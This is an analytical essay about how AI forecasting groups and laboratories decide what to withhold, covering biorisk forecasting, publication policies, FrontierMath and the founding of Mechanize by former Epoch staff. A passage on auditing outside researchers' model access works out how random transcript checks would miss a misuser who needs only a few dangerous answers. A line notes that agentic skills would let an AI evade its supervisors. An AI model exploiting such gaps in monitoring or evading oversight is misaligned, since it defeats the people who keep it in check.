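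Avoiding these topics is consistent with Sevilla's view that talk about scaling would have little effect on large companies. Publicity can draw more new attention to a subject few people have noticed than it could to scaling.

One reader downvoted the question about past objections, arguing that an organisation with secret projects might have to lie about them, and later withdrew the downvote. The worry is reasonable for questions about a particular project, but a count of how often an organisation held something back reveals far less. If forecasting groups published this count every year, donors could see how often it happened, and outsiders would have no sudden silence to interpret like the one Georgii Flerov noticed in 1942.

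### Ajeya Cotra's draft

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive and asked for feedback. She put the full report and a quantitative model written in Python in a public online folder, but asked people not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only its main graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

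Cotra's two reasons were that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and that the report might well contain errors. She had concentrated on the structure of the argument, so many of the inputs were still rough and the estimates were changing. She had written most of the report before July and had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since.

She did not mention information hazards as a concern, though people sometimes cite her request as an example of caution about them. Anyone who wanted the reasoning, including a developer, could download it. Her request to share the report only with its context does help prevent readers from mistaking a curve with a date on it for the considered view of a major funder. It would also have limited the attention the forecast attracted, though nothing she wrote suggests that this was her aim.

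The request depended entirely on readers' goodwill. A forecaster who seriously fears a chart's effect would do better to leave it out of the draft, or to print the main caveat inside the image so that people who copy the chart also copy the caveat.

### Questions about pathogens

The Forecasting Research Institute provides a clearer example of withholding something because it might be dangerous. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, 89 of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. Participants wrote down their reasoning, then joined teams that tried to persuade each other and summarised the best arguments on each side.

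Bridget Williams, who wrote about the biological results with the institute, reports that the organisers kept some questions out of this process, about pathogens that would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years or reduce the population to fewer than 5,000. The organisers feared that participants would generate information hazards while discussing the answers and writing out their reasoning, so they asked only for probabilities, in surveys before and after the tournament.

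The organisers still allowed some discussion of biology. Teams forecast and discussed whether a state or a terrorist group would kill 100,000 people with a biological weapon, and the published summary of their arguments includes the possibility that future weapons could target particular populations. The organisers chose what to exclude by the scale of the catastrophe. That rule is simple to apply, but scale is only roughly related to how useful the reasoning would be to an attacker, because an argument about how to kill 100,000 people could also help someone who wanted to kill many more.

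Leaving out the reasoning made a large disagreement harder to explain. In the second survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, and the median biosecurity expert put it at 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Only seven such experts completed that survey. The two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams and the institute suggest that the experts may have had other dangers in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Written reasons could have shown whether they did, but the organisers were trying not to produce a detailed account of how a pathogen might cause extinction.

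*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Publishing these forecasts was consistent with the policy of the 2022 tournament, which had allowed open discussion of attacks on this scale.

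The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* does tell readers which ability to worry about, and so which one to look for in a model. But it also covers safeguards, including measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Legislators can act on this information about safeguards more easily than attackers can act on a probability.

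### When to slow down

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on designing such tournaments, explains the reasoning behind this kind of caution. Its example of a reckless contest is one in which experts predict which pathogens could most efficiently be edited to cause havoc. Karger and colleagues take a position between people who dislike any restriction on inquiry and people who would veto research whenever an expert can describe a plausible misuse. They expect the first approach to permit studies whose risks far exceed their benefits, and the second to permit almost no research.

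They suggest finding out whether the two camps disagree about facts or about values. In their example, both camps want the same things, but one puts the chance that destructive uses will outpace defences at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 999 in 1,000. Each would change its policy at 10 in 1,000. If publishing brings a benefit B when all goes well and a harm H when it doesn't, that switching point implies

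0.99 × B = 0.01 × H

so both camps consider the harm 99 times as large as the benefit. Their whole dispute is about the probability. Karger and colleagues would ask each camp to predict what the other expects a panel of leading scientists to conclude, in the hope that this brings their estimates together. They concede that people who disagree so strongly about facts are unlikely to share the same values.

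Until someone runs such an exercise, their working rule is to slow down when top scientists "flash amber or red lights" and otherwise to proceed at full speed. In 2022 they thought top scientists were giving such warnings about engineered pandemics.

The rule is hard to apply to AI forecasts. Many leading scientists have warned about AI, but mostly about building it, and some of them want more public forecasting so that governments can prepare. By contrast, a biologist who warns about engineered pandemics is often also warning against publishing the methods. If forecasters followed the rule literally, they would slow down because of warnings that their own work helped to spread.

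### What Metaculus screens out

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, uses a different test. Its *FAQ* tells question writers to imagine someone who wants to change the answer badly enough to interfere in the real world, and not to write the question that way if the interference would be illegal or harmful. For the same reason, writers should not ask when a particular person will die. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* allow exceptions when a question is clearly of wide public interest, and leave that decision to community-elected volunteer moderators.

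This rule deals with incentives, not information. A question about when the first AGI will appear is allowed because someone who wanted an early date would train a better model, which is legal and which many people think is beneficial. Someone who believes building AGI is reckless might disagree, but the rule was not written to settle that disagreement. Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* let moderators remove illegal or offensive material and suspend or ban people who post it. Neither these guidelines nor the rules for questions mention information hazards.

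In June 2022, the month the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament began, Metaculus opened a public contest on global catastrophic biological risks. The *Biosecurity Tournament* (2022) offered $25,000 in prizes for forecasts on 36 questions and ran until January 2025. Metaculus partnered with a pandemic-preparedness charity and a think tank, and planned to share the results with public health experts. The institute also discussed most of its biological questions openly but, unlike Metaculus, asked whether the discussion itself might be harmful.

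Metaculus once let people create private questions for a small group, but it no longer does. Someone with a hazardous question must now ask it publicly on Metaculus or ask it somewhere else.

The AI Futures Project, AI Impacts and the UK AI Security Institute have published detailed forecasts, surveys or test results, but readers can seldom tell from a finished report what its writers left out. The Security Institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models, so it may have to keep some results confidential whether or not they are hazardous.

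### Other reasons to withhold

Organisations often keep information private for reasons other than hazard. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI safety company, applies only to information that would directly advance AGI capabilities, such as leaked training code. It explicitly excludes matters that would merely embarrass the company or damage its reputation. The policy is meant to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage.

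In its 2022 reply, Epoch did not clearly distinguish controversial findings from dangerous ones. It said its staff were good at foreseeing when something "might be controversial" or needed a less conspicuous framing. A controversial finding isn't necessarily dangerous, and a group that treats the two alike may hold back results the public ought to have.

One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask when each would stop applying.

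| Reason | Example | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The topics Epoch avoided in 2022 | When the information is widely known or no longer useful for harm, which may be never |
| Benchmark integrity | METR's private tasks, which developers could otherwise train on | When METR retires the tasks |
| Contract | Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over a mathematics benchmark | When the contract allows disclosure |
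| Commercial interest | The size of GPT-4 | When rivals could gain nothing from it |
| Unfinished work | Cotra's draft | When the final version is ready |
| Avoiding bias | Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens, so that the first answers don't anchor later ones | After a short initial period |
| Privacy | The Forecasting Research Institute declined to name its experts' employers | When the experts agree |

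Outsiders can use such dates to check the reasons they are given for withholding information. A company that withholds a detail for fear of competition should be willing to release it once its rivals have moved on. If it still refuses, it either had another reason or sees no benefit in releasing the detail. An organisation that cites a hazard sets itself no deadline, so outsiders can't check its reason in this way, which makes that reason the easiest to abuse.

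### How laboratories decide

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how AI laboratories and other fields handle risky research. They report that Anthropic had said it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested to TIME that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

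Anthropic has also said that it decides what to publish case by case and treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI progress, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. It has disclosed less about this procedure than Conjecture has about its own, so outsiders can't tell who the reviewers are or how often they block a paper.

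Laboratories can also have commercial reasons to publish, since, as Wasil and colleagues point out, results can attract investment and talented recruits. A company might therefore publish an impressive test score and withhold the dull details that would let a regulator interpret it. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams, complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date.

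They also note that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This favours waiting when the effects are uncertain, but only if the result keeps enough of its value. Suppose a publication has a 60% chance of being worth +2 and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.4. If waiting six months would reveal which it is but halve the benefit, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is better than publishing now. If the delay destroys three-quarters of the benefit, waiting is worth only 0.3.

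Delaying publication by six months may remove most of the value of a chart of the latest models, though it would remove little from a theorem. Trend researchers therefore have less reason to delay than the general argument suggests. But the delay also makes the chart less useful to investors, which reduces some of the harm of publishing it.

| Organisation | Usual practice | Who decides | What it has held back | Stated reason |
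|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Publish by default | In 2022, staff and then trusted partners | At least three projects or pieces of information | Avoiding attention to a topic |
| Open Philanthropy (Cotra's draft) | Full draft shared publicly | Cotra | Nothing, but she asked readers not to spread the graphics alone | Possible errors, and no institutional view yet |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Publish forecasts and summaries of the reasoning | Tournament organisers | Reasoning about the worst pathogens | Information hazards |
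| Metaculus | Publish questions that meet its rules | Moderators | Questions that could reward harmful acts | Preventing harm |
| Anthropic | Case by case | A formal review for difficult cases | Most capabilities research, as of 2023 | Avoiding faster AI progress |

Every organisation in the table decides for itself what to publish, and most rely on their own staff to judge. One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum was to ask at least five peers from different organisations before publishing anything hazardous. Its author thought that unclear norms were making people withhold too much. Outside peers are less likely to share an organisation's blind spots, but consulting them would reveal the hazardous information to at least five more people.

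Researchers also disagree about who should write the rules. In another forum discussion, an alignment researcher wanted people in AI safety to agree on guidelines for their own work without consulting the rest of the field, because those were the people the researcher wanted to keep information from. Someone replied that it would be unwise to exclude people whose research the rules would affect. The first view seems reasonable for a group's own unpublished ideas, but guidelines written this way can't become a norm that frontier developers would follow.

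### Disclosing how much research AI does

The hardest disclosure decisions now concern AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic has published its own measurements of this, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants such reporting to be required.

A figure for the share of research that AI does would be less informative than it sounds. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and finishes it almost instantly, while the remaining work takes people as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

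1 / (1 − f)

If AI does 50% of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. A five-point error therefore makes little difference near 50%, but mistaking 90% for 95% doubles the estimate. The true speed-up could also be much smaller, because AI may be doing extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A regulator would need to know how long whole projects take as well as how much of the work AI does.

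### Is secret development unsafe?

Some people argue that laboratories should disclose far more than this, because developing AGI in secret would leave its safety to a small group of insiders. In one forum debate, a supporter of this view proposed that companies publish their most relevant internal metrics and let employees talk about how they use AI at work. The supporter also proposed giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, to look for flaws and work on alignment.

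The supporter had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but had come to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would probably find out regardless. The supporter compared this to the Manhattan Project, saying it stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so secrecy mainly kept out the people who were supposed to oversee it.

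A critic replied that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so domestic rivals and open-weight developers would learn something new from disclosure. It could help them choose the right research, raise very large investments and train their own models on the outputs of a better one. The critic thought the main disagreement might be over how much this would speed them up.

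Another participant answered that the proposal should be judged differently if a government imposes it on every company, because no company would then give up its secrets alone. Its merit would depend on whether a closer race would reduce spending on safety, and whether that loss would exceed the benefit of involving more people. This participant argued that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

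The critic was sympathetic but raised further doubts. Ideally, information would flow only from reckless companies to careful ones, but a rule that applied to every company would also help the reckless ones. Companies that spend heavily on keeping secrets may also spend heavily on safety, in which case forced openness would hurt the wrong companies. On the other hand, if companies couldn't keep their algorithms secret, they might invest less in finding them, and progress might slow. The critic didn't know how far to trust such reasoning, and estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would do safety spending more harm than good.

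The proposed measures carry different risks, so a government can judge each one separately. Metrics mostly create an attention hazard, which is modest now that the companies have announced how close they think they are. Employees who describe internal systems in detail could easily give away methods. Model access is the most useful measure for safety researchers, but it allows copying and misuse.

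Monitoring would partly help with that last problem. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour sends it the same kinds of request as someone who wants to misuse it, so automatic filters can't easily tell them apart. The critic suggested limiting how much each person could use the models and having human auditors read about 0.1% of the transcripts. If the auditors chose transcripts at random, they would have a 63% chance of reading at least one from someone who produced 1,000 suspicious transcripts, but less than a 10% chance if that person needed only 100. A tight limit on use would make copying a model much harder, but random checks would probably miss someone who needed only a few dangerous answers.

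## From Epoch AI to Mechanize: forecasting researchers who turned to automation

Staff who leave a forecasting organisation take what they have learned with them, even if its reports stay private. In April 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate the whole economy. All three had worked on Epoch's correction of the Chinchilla scaling law. Some people in AI safety felt betrayed, having already lost some trust in Epoch that winter over a deal with OpenAI.

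### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The following month OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI's support for the work until Epoch added a note after this announcement.

Few people noticed until January 2025, when a forum user pointed out the note and said many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see most of them along with their solutions. Besiroglu replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally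 not to train on the problems.

Even without training on a test, a developer can use it to decide which version of a model to keep. Epoch therefore began reserving 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Comparing a model's scores on these problems and the other 250 could reveal a large unfair advantage but not a small one. If the model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance.

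In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which made its client look worse. OpenAI's score may have been higher because it used more computing power or a different version of the problem set.

### The launch of Mechanize

The founders planned to build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data", according to the announcement reproduced in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*. An environment is a simulated workplace where an AI agent gets a computer, some files and a task. A program grades the result. The grade then serves as a reward that teaches the model when it has done well, according to the company's profile on the job board Welcome to the Jungle.

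The founders expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and said they wanted to bring about the abundance from automating that work as soon as possible. Their backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Friedman, Gross and Collison had also invested in Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund.

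Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune, in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Elmore had already complained that people talk too much about timelines. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. He praised the founders' work at Epoch but thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and contribute to runaway AI.

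### What Mechanize has done since

Mechanize began with software engineering. In *Junior Software Engineer*, a job advertisement taken down in April 2026, the company said its engineers made environments "to sell to the leading AI labs" but did not name the labs. TechCrunch had reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic was working with Mechanize.

In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, so the new investors got less than 2% of the company. The next month it released GBA Eval, a test described in 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). The test gives an AI agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Mechanize argued that public tests sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well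 models can program. METR had just found that it needed much longer tasks to keep measuring the best models, and Mechanize had a commercial reason to build such tasks.

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Under the deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) adds that the licence under discussion was non-exclusive, so Mechanize could have kept selling to others.

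The hiring went ahead. By September, Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than a dozen engineers had reportedly moved too, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Guive Assadi became chief executive of what remained of Mechanize. The final price is unclear, but the figure under discussion was three times investors' April valuation of the whole company.

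### Ngo's argument about evaluations

In December 2024, four months before Mechanize launched, Richard Ngo wrote that many people in AI safety had come to see automated AI research as a key source of danger. They were responding by publishing tests of it and raising awareness of it in laboratories, and Ngo worried that someone who wanted to speed it up would do much the same.

He was concerned partly that tests focus developers' attention. He said several laboratory researchers had described a shortage of good tests as a bottleneck.

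Tests and training also use much of the same machinery. To find out whether an agent can do a job, a tester needs tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to grade the attempts. A developer who wants to teach the job by reinforcement learning needs all of these, plus a rule for adjusting the model. In a common version of the rule, each attempt gets a weight

A = r − r̄

where r is its grade and r̄ is the average grade of all the attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25. A tester would report a success rate of 25% and stop. A developer would go on to give each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, then adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

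If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The table shows how often eight attempts would include both successes and failures.

| Model's true success rate | Chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

A test of a dangerous ability is therefore poor training material while models nearly always fail it. It becomes useful for training once they start to succeed, which is also when safety researchers most want to run it.

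The resemblance is limited because METR's original set of tasks was enough to draw a trend but probably far too small for a large training programme, where a model would learn the particular answers. Someone still has to produce tasks in bulk and find flaws in the grading that a model could exploit. That is enough work to support a business, so publishing a small test is much less risky than selling thousands of environments.

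When Mechanize launched, Ngo wrote that the people who identify a source of power over AI are usually not the same people who seize it, but that this time they were. Besiroglu replied that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Ngo conceded that this made them a less typical example, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for his point to stand.

He advised people to pursue such sources of power only in proportion to how well-grounded their motives are. This advice probably would not have stopped the founders, who presumably thought their motives were fine.

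### Does Mechanize make AI more dangerous?

The company's announcement supports this complaint. The founders wanted AI systems that could complete long tasks that lack clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change plans when they met obstacles. An AI system would need the same skills to do research without supervision, or to evade the people supervising it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was more welcoming, because he would rather see companies build specialised AI than general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize had described one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. Ngo was right that the plan was broad, although Mechanize has so far concentrated on programming. Even that focus carries risk, because programming is a large part of AI research.

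The founders gave their reasons in an interview with Patel. They did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. They thought recent breakthroughs had come from enormous increases in compute, and that developers would struggle to go further after perhaps another thousandfold increase, which takes a little over four years at fivefold growth a year. Progress would then slow long before AI could replace everyone.

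thezvi disagreed with nearly all of this but thought it explained the company. If superintelligence is decades away, practical automation brings benefits in the meantime at little risk. If it is close, the same work leaves people less time to prepare. He also noticed that the founders doubted AI would advance quickly because it lacked certain skills, and had then started a company to supply training data for them.

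METR's time horizons have grown rapidly since then, which makes the founders' dates look too late. This doesn't refute them, because METR mostly tests software work, while the founders were considering every job in the economy.

They also value the benefits highly. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be worth more in roles AI cannot perform, and that people could live on rents, dividends and welfare if wages fell. The first claim seems to conflict with a plan for full automation, which would leave no such roles. The second depends on who owns the assets and whether governments share the proceeds. One forum commenter argued that people whose labour is worthless lose much of their protection, because others no longer gain more by trading with them than by taking what they have.

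In a later essay, "The future of AI is already written", the founders argued that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or leave it to others. If this is right, objecting to one company cannot change where AI ends up. But the founders' promise to deliver abundance sooner only makes sense if they can change when full automation arrives, and their critics were complaining about the timing.

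Google's interest in Mechanize weakens an objection that sceptics could reasonably make at its launch, that start-ups with enormous ambitions usually fail. Google trains frontier models itself and evidently expected Mechanize's staff and technology to help. According to IT之家, it hired the staff to work on an area where some of its recent models had done badly. If they succeed, the first effect may be that Google catches up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming. That might not bring the most capable model any sooner, but it would make the race closer, and in several of the race models, close rivals who can see each other's progress take fewer precautions.

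Nobody outside these companies can say how much difference Mechanize has made. Developers build environments themselves and can buy them from other suppliers, so without Mechanize they would still have had some, though fewer or worse ones.

### What came from Epoch

Dyos quotes an X user who called the launch "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capability work. The launch shows that three people who had worked at Epoch wanted to speed up automation, but it doesn't show that any developer, or Mechanize itself, used a particular piece of Epoch's research.

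The clearest link between Epoch and Mechanize is the idea that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than from research. An essay in Epoch's newsletter argued this shortly before Mechanize launched, and the argument became the founders' pitch. The essay was free to read, so any investor or rival could have acted on it.

Other links are only alleged. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks, but there is no public evidence that Mechanize did so. A forum commenter recalled a claim that the founders had worked on something very similar while still at Epoch, but conceded that it would be too strong to say they had definitely built Mechanize there.

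Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched, but Erdil wrote in a post that he and Besiroglu planned to stay "for another month or so". During those weeks they worked for a research group that studies AI companies while owning part of a company that hoped to sell to those companies. They said so publicly, which lets colleagues and readers allow for the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

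### Donors who expected a safety organisation

Epoch received much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. It also asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. Some readers concluded that it shared their worries about AI.

Habryka thought Epoch had clearly presented itself that way. He quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who had written three months before Mechanize launched that he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for. But Sevilla did not join Mechanize, and someone can take a risk seriously and still want AI to advance quickly.

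Tao Lin, who had talked to the three founders over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially concerned about safety. He did not feel betrayed, and described them as former allies in one context. Barnett had also publicly argued against the usual case for AI risk for years, so a donor who read his posts would have known his views.

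To show that Epoch misled its donors, a critic would need to identify a specific promise that it broke, such as a condition in a grant agreement, and nobody seems to have done so. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, long enough for an organisation to honestly change its mind before spending it all. One commenter wondered whether an organisation that does so should offer to return the remaining money. That seems reasonable when the change undermines the purpose of the grant, as when a campaign group switches sides. The argument is weaker for Epoch, because its donors had paid for data and forecasts and received them.

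The complaint that donors were misled is therefore the weakest of the four as an accusation against Epoch. Even if everyone was honest, donors may still regret their grants, which paid the salaries of Mechanize's founders while they built the reputations and contacts that later helped them start the company.

### Epoch's neutrality

When Mechanize launched, Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck. Some readers took this as an endorsement, though organizations usually wish departing colleagues well.

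Sevilla's own opinions caused more argument. He wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, and worried more about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He said he would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, though he didn't think anyone faced that choice.

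Sevilla also said that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit, and that for older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. One commenter compared him to a politician, who shouldn't favour his own mother when voting on a law. Another replied that Epoch could hardly help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive today, so he was favouring present people over future ones. The second commenter describes the preference better, but readers who care a great deal about future people have just as much reason to dislike it.

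Sevilla answered that his opinions were not Epoch's. Its staff disagreed with one another, which he thought helped them work out what would happen. He had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI risk and had become more sceptical as he learned more. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with their outlooks.

That is good evidence that people with opposed views find the data useful, but weaker evidence that the data is unbiased, since they could all be relying on the same mistake. A better test would be to see whether the errors outsiders find in Epoch's estimates tend to favour faster development. Nobody seems to have run this test, but critics could, because Epoch publishes most of its research, including its methods.

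The FrontierMath episode damaged Epoch's neutrality more than the founders' departure did, because a contract restricted what Epoch could tell its own contributors. Besiroglu promised at the time that contributors to future projects would get clearer information about funding and access. Epoch discloses OpenAI's access to the problems on its later pages about FrontierMath. It doesn't seem to have announced a new conflict-of-interest rule after Mechanize launched, such as requiring staff to say early on if they are planning a company.

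### Knowledge that leaves with people

Stricter publishing rules would probably have made no difference to Mechanize. If Epoch had kept all its reports private, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett would still have read them. They would still have known which skills AI models lacked and how to write a test that a model can't easily cheat on. Secrecy might even have helped them, because rival founders would have known less.

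The techniques were not rare. Mechanize's advertisement for junior engineers asked for Python and said no machine learning experience was necessary. The founders more likely brought from Epoch their judgement about which environments to build and a reputation that persuaded investors and AI companies to listen, and a review of drafts could not have withheld either.

Other measures would target staff more directly, but each has a drawback. A confidentiality agreement can protect unpublished test problems but not general skill. An employer could try to forbid staff from joining or starting an AI company for a year or two, but California, where Mechanize is based, makes most such clauses unenforceable. Funders could ask applicants what they think about AI risk. They would have learned a good deal about Barnett this way, but the practice would also push forecasting groups to hire people who agree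 with one another, which would make their mistakes more alike.

Staff also move from industry to forecasting. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI before he led *AI 2027*, and forecasters who know how laboratories work make better forecasts. Restrictions strict enough to keep researchers from leaving for industry would probably also discourage people in industry from joining forecasting organizations.

Google's deal shows how much a developer may value a company's engineers. The terms under discussion would still have let other companies license Mechanize's technology, but the engineers who moved to DeepMind now work only for Google.
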